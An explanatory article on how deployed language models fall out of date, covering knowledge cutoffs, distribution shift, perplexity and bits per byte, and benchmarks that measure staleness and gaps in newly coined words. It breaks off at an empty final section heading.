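# Keeping deployed language models up to date: distribution shift, missing concepts and the speed of retraining

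## What training fixes in a language model and what can change afterwards

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are built on such models. A developer trains the model on a very large body of text, gathered up to some date, and then offers it to the public for months or years. After that date, governments fall, companies rename their products, and people coin words for things that previously had no name. How anyone can keep a deployed model current depends on which parts of the system can still change after training.

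### Training, use and the knowledge cutoff

A model handles text in tokens, pieces that may be a whole word or part of one. For Claude a token comes to about 3.5 English characters, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model works through its training text and at every position assigns a probability to each token that could come next. The training procedure then looks at the token that did come next. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of methods for letting models go on learning, write the quantity that pretraining minimises as

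$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

where T is the number of tokens in the text and w_t is the token at position t. This loss is low when the model gave a high probability to what the writer actually wrote. After each batch of text the procedure nudges the model's weights, the numbers that determine all these probabilities, in the direction that would have made the loss a little lower. Nobody enters facts one at a time. A model that meets "the capital of France is Paris" often enough ends up giving "Paris" a high probability in that position, and Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a short course for users, describes such facts as a side effect of learning to predict text.

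After pretraining, a language model can continue documents but follows instructions poorly. Post-training turns it into an assistant, first with example instructions and good responses to them, then with human judgements about which of several responses is better. Developers still work in this order. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes pretraining followed by "rigorous post-training and fine-tuning" to shape the model's behaviour.

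Using a language model, unlike training it, does not change its weights. The program reads the weights, computes probabilities for the next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats. It has no known right answer to compare its output with, so it computes no loss and never updates the weights, even if the model answers millions of questions in a day. Anthropic's *Models overview* tells customers that a dated version of a model is the same on every platform and does not change.

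The contents of the context window can still change after training. The window is the text that the model can take into account at one time, including its instructions and its own output so far. For the largest Claude models, it holds up to a million tokens, which Anthropic compares to three copies of *Moby-Dick*. Someone who pastes this morning's newspaper into the window can get correct answers about this morning's news. The model appears to remember the conversation because the application sends all of it back through the model at every turn. A new conversation starts without the newspaper. Some products have the model write notes that the application adds to the window next time, but this doesn't change the weights. Doing a new task from explanations or examples in the window is called in-context learning. Researchers disagree about how far it extends to concepts that are really new.

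Use can affect weights indirectly, because companies may keep conversations and train a later model on them. Anthropic (2026) lists user feedback, and data that users have explicitly permitted for training, among the possible training data for Claude Sonnet 5.5. A user's correction might therefore reach a future model, but the model that the user corrected will make the same mistake for the next person.

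The knowledge cutoff is the date after which a model's training data contains little or nothing, but the model's knowledge can become less reliable well before that date. Anthropic said that the training data for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, ran to July 2025, but that the model's knowledge was "most extensive and reliable" only through January 2025. This is probably because people keep writing about an event for years, so text collected in July 2025 contains far more about the summer of 2024 than about June 2025. The model's reliable knowledge was therefore already about eight months old at release. The delay can be shorter. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July 2026, gives a cutoff of May 2026.

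### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is the general name for a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use. To see what can differ, call the input x and the right output y. For an assistant, x might be a question and y a correct answer. The joint distribution p(x, y) gives the probability of meeting each pair, and it always splits into two factors:

$$p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$$

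The joint distribution of inputs and outputs is the product of two factors, how often each input turns up and how likely each output is to be right given that input. If the joint distribution has changed, at least one of these factors has changed.

Suppose an assistant answers 95% of tax questions and 70% of visa questions correctly. If nine in ten questions concern taxes and the rest concern visas, its overall accuracy is 92.5%. A year later, visas make up four in ten questions, and its accuracy drops to 85%. The drop comes entirely from a change in p(x), the distribution of questions, because the correct answer to each question is the same as before.

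The right answer to "Has the USA ever had a female Vice President?" changed from no to yes in January 2021. This is a change in p(y|x), since people can go on asking the question in the same words and at the same rate. *Mind the Gap* (Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues, 2021) uses the question to argue that models should keep up with time.

The pandemic changed both factors. People began to ask about COVID-19, a term absent from news text before late 2019. The sensible answers to some old questions, such as whether to go to work with a slight cough, also changed.

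Statisticians call a change in p(x) alone covariate shift. A change in p(y|x) alone is called concept shift or concept drift, as in *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of software that predicts what students know. Despite the name, a clear example of concept shift is a new vice president, which nobody needs a new concept to understand. Lacking an idea needed to understand new material is a separate problem, called a conceptual gap.

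*An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts* (2021) puts the two parts on one scale. Mix old examples with new ones and let t record which collection each example came from. Then

$$I(x,y;\,t) = I(x;\,t) + I(y;\,t \mid x)$$

where I measures, in bits, how much one thing reveals about another. A question about COVID-19 infections gives away its period by itself, and so adds to the first term. The question about the vice president gives nothing away until one sees the answer next to it, so it adds to the second. With equal numbers of old and new examples the total cannot exceed one bit.

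The split depends on what counts as input, though. Michel's thesis *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) attributes some changes in p(y|x) to an "unknown context", something that affects the right answer but is missing from x. Its example is the word "queer", which can be an insult or a chosen identity depending on who is speaking. The date can also be missing context. If the question about the vice president includes "as of March 2021", it becomes a new input with one permanent answer. This moves the shift from p(y|x) to p(x), but it doesn't give the model the answer.

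A model's inputs alone can't show that the correct answers have changed. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, in its chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift*, gives the example of all cats becoming "dogs" and all dogs becoming "cats" overnight while the pictures stay the same. Similarly, a developer who watches only what users ask will notice the sudden interest in COVID-19 but miss the change of vice president. Detecting that change requires up-to-date correct answers.

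When only the input distribution p(x) has shifted, a standard correction is to retrain on the old examples, weighting each by how much more common inputs like it have become. But Dive into Deep Learning points out that this requires every new input to have had some chance of appearing in the old data. An input that had no chance of appearing would need an infinite weight. For example, text from 2018 contains nothing about COVID-19, so reweighting it can't teach a model about the disease.

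### A changed fact, a new word, a new concept

The factors describe what happened to the data. They leave open what the model lacks, and that can be quite different things.

A language model may lack a fact that changed after it was trained. For example, it may name a country's former prime minister after a new one has taken office. Its training already covers what a prime minister is and that prime ministers get replaced, so a one-sentence correction is enough to fix the answer.

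A model may also lack a word or a name. Lazaridou and colleagues found that about 27% of the distinct words in each month of a large news collection had never occurred in the training period. Many of these were presumably misspellings and passing names, but they also included "Brexiteers" and "MeToo". A model can process such a word by breaking it into smaller tokens it already has, but it has learned nothing about what the word refers to. Often a short explanation in familiar terms is enough, such as that "Novichok", which appeared often in British newspapers in 2018, is a nerve agent.

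A new concept is harder to supply when other new concepts depend on it. For example, a model trained on no text after 2007 predates the blockchain, a ledger that many parties maintain together without a central keeper. A hard fork can be defined for this model as a change of rules after which a blockchain splits in two, but that definition uses a word that also needs explaining. The same is true of "proof of stake" and "smart contract". Defining these terms one by one helps little, because each depends on the missing concept of a blockchain.

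The boundaries between these are matters of degree. One could describe a shared ledger in the language of 2007, so a model that knew enough about databases and cryptography had less to learn than one that did not. COVID-19 began as the name of a disease and was easy to define, but within weeks people could hardly discuss it without related concepts such as lockdowns and social distancing. Lazaridou and colleagues mention "MeToo" twice, once as a new word and once as a concept whose public meaning had changed. They also use a threshold for newness, counting a word as emerging if it occurs at least 50 times in the later text and was either absent from the training text or at least five times rarer there.

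Developers can keep an existing model up to date in four ways. Retrieval fetches documents when a question is asked and places them in the context window. Fine-tuning trains the finished model further on a comparatively small dataset. Continued pretraining starts from the existing weights and resumes text prediction on newer text. Learning during use means that the deployed system retains what it encounters, either by updating its weights as it works or by writing to a lasting store. Any method that alters the weights risks catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a model trains on new material. Building a new model from scratch avoids that risk, but Chen and colleagues consider it too expensive for frequent updates.

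### Perplexity and bits per byte

Choosing among these remedies requires measuring how far behind a model is, and the most common measures come from the pretraining loss. Suppose a model reads "She won the vote" as four tokens and assigns them probabilities of 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 in turn. A token with probability 1/8 has a loss of 3 bits, because 8 is 2 to the power of 3. The four losses are 3, 2, 1 and 2 bits, an average of 2 bits per token. Perplexity is 2 raised to this average, which is 4 here. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1, and guessing uniformly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would give a perplexity of 50,000.

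Lazaridou and colleagues trained two models on equal amounts of news, one on text up to September 2017 and the other on text that included 2018 and 2019. On news from 2018 and 2019, the older model had a perplexity of 22.45 per word and the newer one 21.11. The older model's perplexity was about 6% higher, a difference of 0.09 bits per word. This difference looks tiny because the average includes every word, even those like "the" and "won" that have not changed.

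Perplexity has an awkward dependence on how the model cuts up text. Imagine a second model that splits the same sentence into eight tokens and also spends 8 bits on the whole. It has predicted the sentence exactly as well as the first, yet its perplexity per token is 2 instead of 4. Lazaridou and colleagues met this problem, since each of their models had its own tokenizer (the component that does the cutting), and they got round it by adding up the bits for each whole word. A more general solution is to divide by bytes, the units in which computers store text; a plain English letter or space takes one. "She won the vote" is 16 bytes long, so both models score 8/16, or 0.5 bits per byte. In terms of the loss,

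$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\ln 2 \times \text{bytes per token}}$$

with the loss in natural logarithms. *Parameter Golf* (2026), on a challenge to build compact language models, gives realistic values. The starting model scored 1.2244 bits per byte with tokens of about 2.4 bytes, which works out to a perplexity of roughly 7.7 per token. With a larger vocabulary, whose tokens average 3.7 bytes, the same score in bits per byte would mean a perplexity of about 23.

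*Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) disputes the claim, often made by researchers, that bits per byte is independent of the tokenizer. The unit is the same for every model, but the tokenizer affects both how many tokens a text is split into and how many bits the model needs to encode each one. A gap in bits per byte between two developers' models can therefore reflect their tokenizers as well as what the models learned, and only part of it, if any, comes from one model having been trained on more recent text.

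## Measuring how far a deployed model has fallen behind

To measure how stale a model is, a tester first estimates when its knowledge actually stops, then collects questions whose answers became public on known days before and after that point. The tester gives the same questions to a comparable model trained more recently. If none exists, the baseline is the model's own score on questions from the period it covers well. Plotting the difference in scores against the months since the cutoff shows how quickly the model falls behind. A single score can't show how stale the model is, because it also depends on the tokenizer, the size of the model and the difficulty of the test.

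### Finding where the knowledge stops

A model's effective cutoff is the date at which its knowledge drops off, which may differ from the date its developer published. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) estimate it in *LLMLagBench* by quizzing models about the news. They gathered about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, had a language model draft some 8,400 questions from them, and kept the 1,713 (about seven a week) that nobody could reliably have answered before the news broke. A typical question asks on what date the actor Adan Canto died. A language model grades each answer from 0 to 2 by how well it matches the reference answer. On a sample of 500 questions, its grades agreed closely with those of two human annotators.

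An algorithm then looks for changepoints, dates at which the average grade shifts. In its simplest form it cuts the time-ordered grades s into stretches so as to minimise

$$\sum_{k}\sum_{i \in \text{stretch } k}(s_i-\bar{s}_k)^2+\beta K$$

where s̄_k is the average grade in stretch k, K is the number of cuts and β is a fixed charge for each cut. More cuts always fit the grades better, so the charge ensures that only a large and lasting shift earns one. The results often differ from what developers state, and differ even more from what the models answer when someone asks them for their cutoff:

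| Model | Stated by the developer | Detected drops | The model's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | November 2024 | November 2024, January 2025 | late 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 | April 2024 |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | August 2024 | February 2023, May 2024 | November 2023 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (OpenAI) | July 2024 | September 2023 | September 2021 |

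Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events before February 2023, 0.93 on events between then and December 2024, and 0.05 on later events. Its knowledge ends close to its stated cutoff, but its coverage of events declines well before that date.

A model's effective cutoff may be early because people had not yet written much about recent events, but there are other possible reasons. Pęzik and colleagues cite earlier work by Jeffrey Cheng and others, who traced early effective cutoffs to outdated pages in web crawls and to filters that failed to remove duplicates. Later training stages can also add a small amount of newer material to a model trained mostly on older text. Post-training can teach a model to decline questions about events after a declared date, even if pretraining covered them, so Pęzik and colleagues count refusals separately. Grok 4 refused 6.5% of questions about events before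 its first drop in score and 77% of those after its last. GPT-OSS-120B refused only 32% after its drop while averaging 0.19 out of 2, so it gave many wrong answers about recent events where other models would have declined.

The early drops may be misleading, though. Eleven models from nine developers have their first changepoint on 19 or 26 February 2023. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Claude Sonnet 4's first drop might mark the end of its initial pretraining data, but nine developers are unlikely to have stopped collecting text in the same fortnight. The questions may have become harder at that point, or the developers may have relied on the same public web data.

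A model's effective cutoff varies by subject. People write about an American election within minutes, but they write about a change in Polish tax law more slowly and in fewer places, so training data collected up to the same date contains less text about the tax change. All the LLMLagBench questions come from eleven British and American news outlets, so the cutoff dates it detects hold for the kind of news these outlets cover. A developer whose customers are mostly accountants or nurses should repeat the test with questions from their customers' field.

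### Writing dated questions

A document's publication date is a poor guide to how recent its contents are. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Outdated?*, measured how well models predicted newly published text. The models got gradually worse at predicting BBC news over time, but their predictions of new Wikipedia text stayed about as good. GPT-4o classified a sample of the texts, labelling 98% of the Wikipedia pieces as historical and 92% of the BBC pieces as recent. A test made from new Wikipedia articles would therefore make an outdated model look up to date.

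One solution is to start from dated facts. *Dynamic Benchmarking of Masked Language Models on Temporal Concept Drift* (Margatina, Wang and colleagues, 2023) takes them from Wikidata, a public database that records when many of its entries were true, and sorts them for each quarter into unchanged, updated, new and deleted. If a model also gets worse on the unchanged facts, it has some problem other than staleness. Strict scoring can count trivial mistakes as errors. For example, a model trained on tweets up to the end of 2019 identified the right prime minister of Britain but filled in his surname as "Boris".

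Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024), in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, automated question writing so that the test never runs out of new questions. Their benchmark, Daily Oracle, uses six news articles a day, three chosen at random and three on prominent topics. A language model summarises what is new in each article, then writes two yes/no questions, one answered yes and one answered no, and two multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. A language model then gives each question up to two points on each of seven criteria, including whether the answer was unavailable before publication and whether the wording reveals it. Only questions with at least 13 of the 14 points are kept. This produced 31,510 questions for 2020 to 2024.

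Four people checked 60 of the questions, and their combined verdict matched the automatic filter's 85% of the time, although they agreed only moderately with each other. Some weak questions get through the filter. One published example asks how many American states the path of the April 2024 solar eclipse would cross, which astronomers could have worked out decades earlier.

Questions about events don't test whether a model relies on outdated standards. Pęzik and colleagues asked Meta's Llama 3.1 70B whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed intervention. The model applied older, laxer American thresholds and didn't mention that the European Union had adopted this value as its limit in February 2024. The question included no date or event, and a user would have no reason to suspect that the answer was out of date.

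### Comparing with an up-to-date model

Lazaridou and colleagues compared a stale model, whose training text ended in 2017, with an up-to-date control, and their method is still a good template. They tested both models on 1,000 documents from each month of 2018 and 2019 and recorded how much higher the stale model's perplexity was than the control's each month. They used a control because some months contain longer documents, which raise perplexity for both models.

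The overall difference between the stale model and the control was about 6% on a public news collection, 8% on scientific abstracts and 16% on a larger news collection. On all three, the gap widened as the test months moved further from the end of the stale model's training. The stale model did badly on names and numbers, and fell behind faster on politics and sport than on lifestyle. These percentages depend partly on how much recent text the control was trained on. Text from 2018 and 2019 made up only 6% of its training data in the public news collection but 35% in the larger one, which gave it a much bigger advantage there.

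Lazaridou and colleagues also trained a stale model that was 60% larger. Its perplexity was 5.5% lower overall, but it fell behind at a rate statistically indistinguishable from the smaller one's. By the end of 2019, the smaller, up-to-date control outperformed it. Both models had fewer than half a billion weights, which is tiny by current standards, and models have since grown by far more than 60%. Larger models probably still fall behind, because no increase in size can tell a model about events that happened after its training text was written, but they may well do so at a different rate.

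Loureiro, Barbieri and colleagues (2022), in *TimeLMs*, published enough numbers to work through a calculation. They trained a model on tweets up to the end of 2019, then updated it every quarter with 4.2 million more and kept each version. Their measure is pseudo-perplexity, for which the model predicts each token in turn from the words on both sides of it. Lower is better, but the values aren't comparable with ordinary perplexity. Call the stale model's score on tweets from quarter t P_s(t), and the control's P_c(t). There are two natural ways to express the degradation:

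$$\text{rise}=\frac{P_s(t)-P_s(t_0)}{P_s(t_0)} \qquad\qquad \text{gap}=\frac{P_s(t)-P_c(t)}{P_c(t)}$$

Here t₀ is the last quarter in the stale model's training. The version updated through March 2020 scored 4.521 on tweets from that quarter and 5.140 on tweets from the end of 2021. Its rise is 0.619/4.521, or 13.7% (Loureiro and colleagues give 13.68%). On the same late-2021 tweets, the version updated through December 2021 scored 4.463, which makes the gap 0.677/4.463, or 15.2%. The same sums for every quarter give the curve:

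| Tweets from | Early-2020 model | Late-2021 model | Rise | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan–Mar 2020 | 4.521 | 4.467 | 0% | 1.2% |
| Apr–Jun 2020 | 4.625 | 4.455 | 2.3% | 3.8% |
| Jul–Sep 2020 | 4.699 | 4.330 | 3.9% | 8.5% |
| Oct–Dec 2020 | 4.692 | 4.263 | 3.8% | 10.1% |
| Jan–Mar 2021 | 4.862 | 4.351 | 7.5% | 11.7% |
| Apr–Jun 2021 | 4.952 | 4.381 | 9.5% | 13.0% |
| Jul–Sep 2021 | 5.043 | 4.402 | 11.5% | 14.6% |
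| Oct–Dec 2021 | 5.140 | 4.463 | 13.7% | 15.2% |

The gap shows that the model kept getting staler in late 2020, although the rise alone suggests that it stopped. The tweets from that autumn were easier to predict, and the newer model's score improved on them more than the older model's did.

The gap is also an imperfect measure, because the newer model had trained on about 29 million more tweets. Loureiro and colleagues tested how much this matters by training one version on twice as many tweets from the third quarter of 2021 and none from the fourth. On fourth-quarter tweets, the ordinary third-quarter version scored 4.565, the version with doubled third-quarter data 4.534 and the fourth-quarter version 4.463 (lower is better). So roughly 30% of the improvement came from having more tweets of any date, and the rest from having recent ones.

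### Why some tasks hold up

A model's perplexity can rise without the model getting worse at its job. In *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on eight tasks with training data from different years. They measured performance by F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 100 here. Over five years, the score fell by as much as 40 points for telling Republican politicians' tweets from Democratic ones, but by as little as one point for guessing the star rating of a restaurant review.

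Agarwal and Nenkova (2021), in *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks*, studied four tasks in which the right answer for a given text never changes: finding names in tweets, restoring capital letters, judging the sentiment of product reviews and assigning newspaper articles to sections. On some of these tasks, models built on pretrained ones did not get worse with time, but training on more recent examples improved the results on all four.

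These two findings sound contradictory, but they measure different changes. If M(i, j) is the score of a model trained on period i and tested on period j, then deterioration is M(i, j+1) − M(i, j), the change in score when the same model is tested on later data. Agarwal and Nenkova use "adaptation" for M(i+1, j) − M(i, j), the change when a newer model is tested on the same data. They object that most earlier studies fixed one test period and so could only measure adaptation. Luu and colleagues fixed the test period deliberately, because test sets from different years may not be equally hard.

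Luu and colleagues' results on political tweets show why it is useful to measure both the total drop in a model's score and the part that retraining would recover. A model fine-tuned on 2015 tweets scored 91.4 on tweets from 2015 and 48.4 on tweets from 2020, a drop of 43 points. A model fine-tuned on 2020 tweets scored 78.0 on the 2020 test. Retraining would therefore recover about 30 of the 43 points, and the other 13 or so reflect the task becoming harder even for a model trained on current data. The total drop is more relevant to a company worried about user complaints, while the recoverable part helps it decide whether to pay for retraining.

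Whether accuracy on a task decays as a model ages depends mostly on where the answer comes from. Lazaridou and colleagues asked models who held various government posts in 2019, and accuracy was substantially lower for models whose training text ended earlier. When they supplied a news article along with each question about it, models trained on text up to the end of 2008 and up to the end of 2009 scored identically on questions from 2009, since both could copy the answer from the article.

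When a task involves no changing facts, how far a model falls behind depends partly on how quickly the language changes. Restaurant reviewers use much the same words every year, while politicians move on to new subjects. The mix of correct answers can also change. In Luu and colleagues' data, Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in 2015, and the reverse was true by 2020. Pretraining also seems to protect a model. When Agarwal and Nenkova trained networks on the same examples but started them from random word representations, the networks' performance deteriorated dramatically over time. A network trained only on its task's examples has little information about new wording, whereas a pretrained model has seen most of the words elsewhere.

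### Scores of chatbots before and after release

Developers of commercial chatbots rarely let outsiders see the probabilities needed to calculate perplexity, so tests of these models count correct answers instead. Zhu and colleagues' benchmark, FreshBench, uses 2,769 questions from Good Judgment Open, a website where people forecast world events. GPT-4o correctly answered 62% of the questions for the period before its release and 39% of those for the period after. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 63% to 35%.

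Much of this fall probably comes from the model no longer being able to recall the answers, rather than from a loss of forecasting skill. Many of the answers from before release were in its training text, but it had to predict the later ones. Zhu and colleagues treat the release date as the training cutoff, although models are usually released months after it. Their "before" period therefore includes some events that the model had never read about, which makes the fall look smaller than it is. They conclude that stronger models decline faster, but a model that starts at 63% can fall further than one that starts at 23%, and models released in different months faced different questions.

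Dai and colleagues report that models' accuracy on Daily Oracle fell by an average of 21.55% on yes/no questions and 11.33% on multiple-choice questions between January 2020 and December 2024. They found a gradual decline, whereas Zhu and colleagues found sharp fluctuations. They attribute the difference to forecasting websites, whose questions are sparse in early years and unevenly spread over time. Giving the models recent news articles raised their accuracy but did not remove the downward trend. Dai and colleagues take this as evidence that models need continual updating, though somewhat harder questions in later years could also produce this trend.

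The two percentages aren't directly comparable either, because guessing gets half of the yes/no questions right and a quarter of the multiple-choice ones. With c for the score from guessing, a fairer scale is

$$\frac{\text{accuracy}-c}{1-c}$$

If a model's accuracy on yes/no questions falls from 70% to 60%, it has lost half of its advantage over random guessing. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1, its score has fallen from 0.4 to 0.2.

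FreshBench and LLMLagBench tested chatbots from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to current models. Their methods still work on newer models if the questions are new. For Claude Opus 5, which has a stated cutoff of May 2026, the relevant scores are those on questions about events from the summer of 2026 onward.

### Leaks, harder questions and hidden search

Once a test is public, its questions and answers can end up in the next model's training data. Suppose that, without any leak, a model would get 60% of older questions and 40% of recent ones right. If a quarter of the older questions have leaked and the model answers all of those correctly, its score on older questions rises to 70%, and the apparent decline grows from 20 points to 30. A leak of recent questions would hide part of the decline. Loureiro and colleagues suspected a similar leak in a test of irony in tweets,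 where the model BERTweet scored 82.1 and the next best 64.5. The test's makers had collected ironic tweets by their #irony hashtag, and BERTweet was the only model in the comparison trained on tweets from the same years, possibly with the hashtags still attached.

The test material can also suddenly become harder or easier for reasons unrelated to the model. Twitter raised its character limit in late 2017, and tweets from 2018 are longer and mention more names. Agarwal and Nenkova warn that a study with 2018 as its only test year would exaggerate the benefit of retraining. Zhu and colleagues noticed that scientific papers abruptly became easier for models to predict around March 2024, and suggest that scientists had begun to write more like chatbots. Testing over several periods, with a control model in each, guards against being misled by either kind of change.

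Web search can hide how far a model has fallen behind, and it is hard to spot because many products search without telling the user. Suppose a model on its own would correctly answer 70% of questions about events before its cutoff and 10% of questions about events after it. If the product searches the web for half of the questions in each group and gets 80% of those right, the scores become 75% and 45%. The measured fall is then 30 points instead of 60. The 30-point figure may suit a customer who wants to know how well the product works, but a developer deciding whether to retrain the model needs the 60-point figure.

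A tester should therefore switch off search and other tools where possible, and include some questions about events after the model's release. If a downloaded model answers one of these correctly, it must have guessed or been graded wrongly. Pęzik and colleagues found that one model got full marks on 20 of 252 questions (7.9%) about events after its cutoff, which gives an idea of how often to expect this. If a commercial chatbot scores far above that on last week's news, it is probably searching, or the vendor has replaced the model.

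## Telling a missing concept from a missing fact

Two models with the same score on recent questions can need different fixes. One sentence in the context window is enough to supply a missing fact, but a model that lacks a concept may repeat that sentence correctly and still reason wrongly from it. Supplying more facts may then improve the model little.

### How a conceptual gap arises

A language model forms a representation of every word it reads, even a new one. For each token in the word, it looks up an embedding, a list of numbers that training adjusted to reflect how people used that token. Later steps combine these embeddings with information from the surrounding text. The model therefore interprets "doomscrolling", the habit of spending too long on bad news online, largely from its parts. This often produces a good guess, but not always. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models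 with Neologisms* (Zheng, Ritter and Xu, 2024) gives an example in which a model translated "doomscrolling" into Chinese as something like "the rolling of doom".

New ideas are harder to spot when they are expressed in familiar words. In some bars, a customer who orders an "angel shot" is telling the bartender that they are in danger. A model that Zheng and colleagues tested defined the term as a cocktail of whiskey and cream, substituting the nearest concept it had already learned. The answer is fluent and plausible, so a new bartender would have no reason to doubt it.

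When several new ideas depend on one another, a model can define each of them and still go wrong when combining them. For example, a model whose training text ends in 2007 could repeat that a hard fork splits a blockchain in two. But if asked whether someone who held coins before the split has coins on both branches afterwards, it might treat the ledger as a company's database and answer that the company will decide. The correct answer is yes, because both branches share the same history up to the split. The chance of a misreading also grows with the number of new ideas involved. If a model has a 70% chance of reading each idea correctly and an answer depends on four of them, it will read all four correctly only about 24% of the time, assuming the errors are independent.

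### What one new word does to a translation

Zheng and colleagues measured how much new words hurt machine translation, using 100 English sentences that each contained a new word or phrase. They made a copy of each sentence with a common word in place of the new one, and had people judge Chinese translations of both versions. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and commercial services such as Google Translate translated 34–47% of the original sentences correctly, compared with 67–73% of the copies. Most of the errors were mistranslations or literal translations. Even words that had emerged before 2020 were translated less accurately than common ones, although many of them were probably in the models' training data.

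GPT-4's results suggest that not knowing the words explains only part of the drop. Zheng and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4 could choose each word to fill a gap in a passage, define it, and accept a correct definition of it as correct. GPT-4 passed all three tests for 64 of the 100 words, yet it translated only 53% of the sentences containing those words well. For the 13 words on which it failed at least two tests, it translated 31% of the sentences well.

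GPT-4 got 46% of all 100 sentences right. If it had done as well on every word as on those it knew, it would have reached about 53%, still well short of the 67–73% for common words. Not knowing the word therefore seems to explain only a quarter to a third of the drop. This estimate is rough because the samples are small and the words GPT-4 knew may also have been easier to translate. Some of the remaining drop may occur because many new words have no settled Chinese equivalent, so a translator has to paraphrase. A model may also be able to define a word but not use it, so a test for conceptual gaps should ask for more than definitions.

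### NEO-BENCH

Zheng and colleagues then built NEO-BENCH, a benchmark of 2,505 English words and phrases that mostly emerged between 2020 and 2023. They found 1,005 of them by counting words in monthly Reddit posts, keeping the uncommon ones and using Google search statistics to select those that had become popular. This cut 74,542 candidates to 9,590, which they checked by hand, finding that about one in ten was a new word in wide use. Counting single words misses phrases, so they also searched for news headlines of the form "…: What is it?", which yielded another 1,100. The last 400 came from a slang collection and a Twitter bot that posts words when *The New York Times* first uses them.

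The benchmark has four tasks. Models translate 240 sentences, fill gaps in 750 passages by choosing from a list, and define 750 words without any context. In the fourth task, the tester puts a new word into the gap in a passage, measures the perplexity, and ranks it against the perplexities of 5,000 common words in the same gap. On average, the new words ranked 463rd, while familiar words chosen to fit the passage ranked 45th.

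Older models, namely BART, T5, Flan-T5 and GPT-J, released between 2019 and 2022, did badly, averaging 32% on filling gaps and 12% on definitions. The largest versions of Meta's Llama 2 did better than the smallest, by about 10% on filling gaps and 6% on definitions. Perhaps a larger model is better at working out a word from its context, which helps less when there is no context.

Perplexity is a poor guide to conceptual gaps, and a developer who monitors nothing else would be likely to overlook the worst misreadings. Words coined for new things, such as "long covid", had the highest perplexity, but the models defined and translated them best. The models did worst on old words with new meanings, such as "ice" for a petrol car parked in a charging space for electric ones, even though these had the lowest perplexity. They predicted the familiar word easily and then interpreted it in its old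 sense.

All these scores are out of date. The newest models tested in NEO-BENCH are from early 2024, and current models have trained on plenty of text containing its words. A current model might score well only because words like "doomscrolling" are no longer new to it, so a tester would need to use the same method to collect new words from text written after the model's cutoff.

### Training a single new word

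A developer can also add a word to a model directly, without waiting for it to turn up in training text. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, did this with Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. They added one new word to its vocabulary and trained only that word's embedding, leaving the rest of the model frozen. In each training example, a question ended with a request for an answer of the new kind, and a response of the intended kind followed, such as a single sentence. With e for the new embedding, x for the request and y for the response, the simplest version of the training minimises

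$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log P(y \mid x;\, e)\right]$$

This is essentially the pretraining loss, but training changes only e. Hewitt and colleagues got better results from a loss that also favours the intended response over the model's usual one.

They trained words for seven kinds of answer, using 2,100 examples for each, and tested them on 100 other questions. To score a word, let b be a measure of the model's usual behaviour, t the same measure for the training responses, and m the measure when the request includes the word. Then

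$$\text{share of gap closed}=\frac{m-b}{t-b}$$

Gemma's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the single-sentence training responses averaged 1.2. An average of 22 sentences would therefore close about half of the gap. The trained words closed 92% of it on average.

Hewitt and colleagues then asked Gemma what its new words meant. Its training had included no descriptions of them, but it said that the answers the "wrong answer" word refers to show "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt". To check such descriptions, the researchers used plug-in evaluation, which replaces the new word in a request with Gemma's description and measures whether the description changes the answers in the same way as the word. To produce the longer descriptions, they asked Gemma twelve questions and had a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condense its replies into an instruction.

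| Kind of answer | Trained word | Longer description | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

A figure above 100% means that the answers went further than the training responses did.

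Some of the synonyms looked like mistakes. In an early experiment, the model gave "lack" as a synonym for the word that produced single-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, closing 65% of the gap, and cut the median for Gemini 2.5 Flash from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call this a machine-only synonym, a word that looks unrelated to a human reader but has the same effect on a model.

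These experiments mostly show how to supply a missing word. Gemma could already write short or flattering answers, and the new embedding added another way to request them. The closest thing to a new concept was a word, with no everyday English equivalent, for answers that a stronger Gemini model would assign a higher probability than a reference answer. The trained word succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 28% for five examples in the prompt. Even here, the frozen model must already have been able to produce such answers.

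The trained word's advantage over examples in the prompt may also be limited to small models. On the seven simpler kinds of answer, Gemma did far worse with ten examples than with a trained word, whereas the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did quite well from the examples alone. It is also unclear when a model can describe what it has learned. In a summary of the work, *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, Hewitt says that nobody has yet characterised the conditions, and asks whether models can do this less often when particular words are a weaker clue to the task.

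### A procedure for diagnosing the gap

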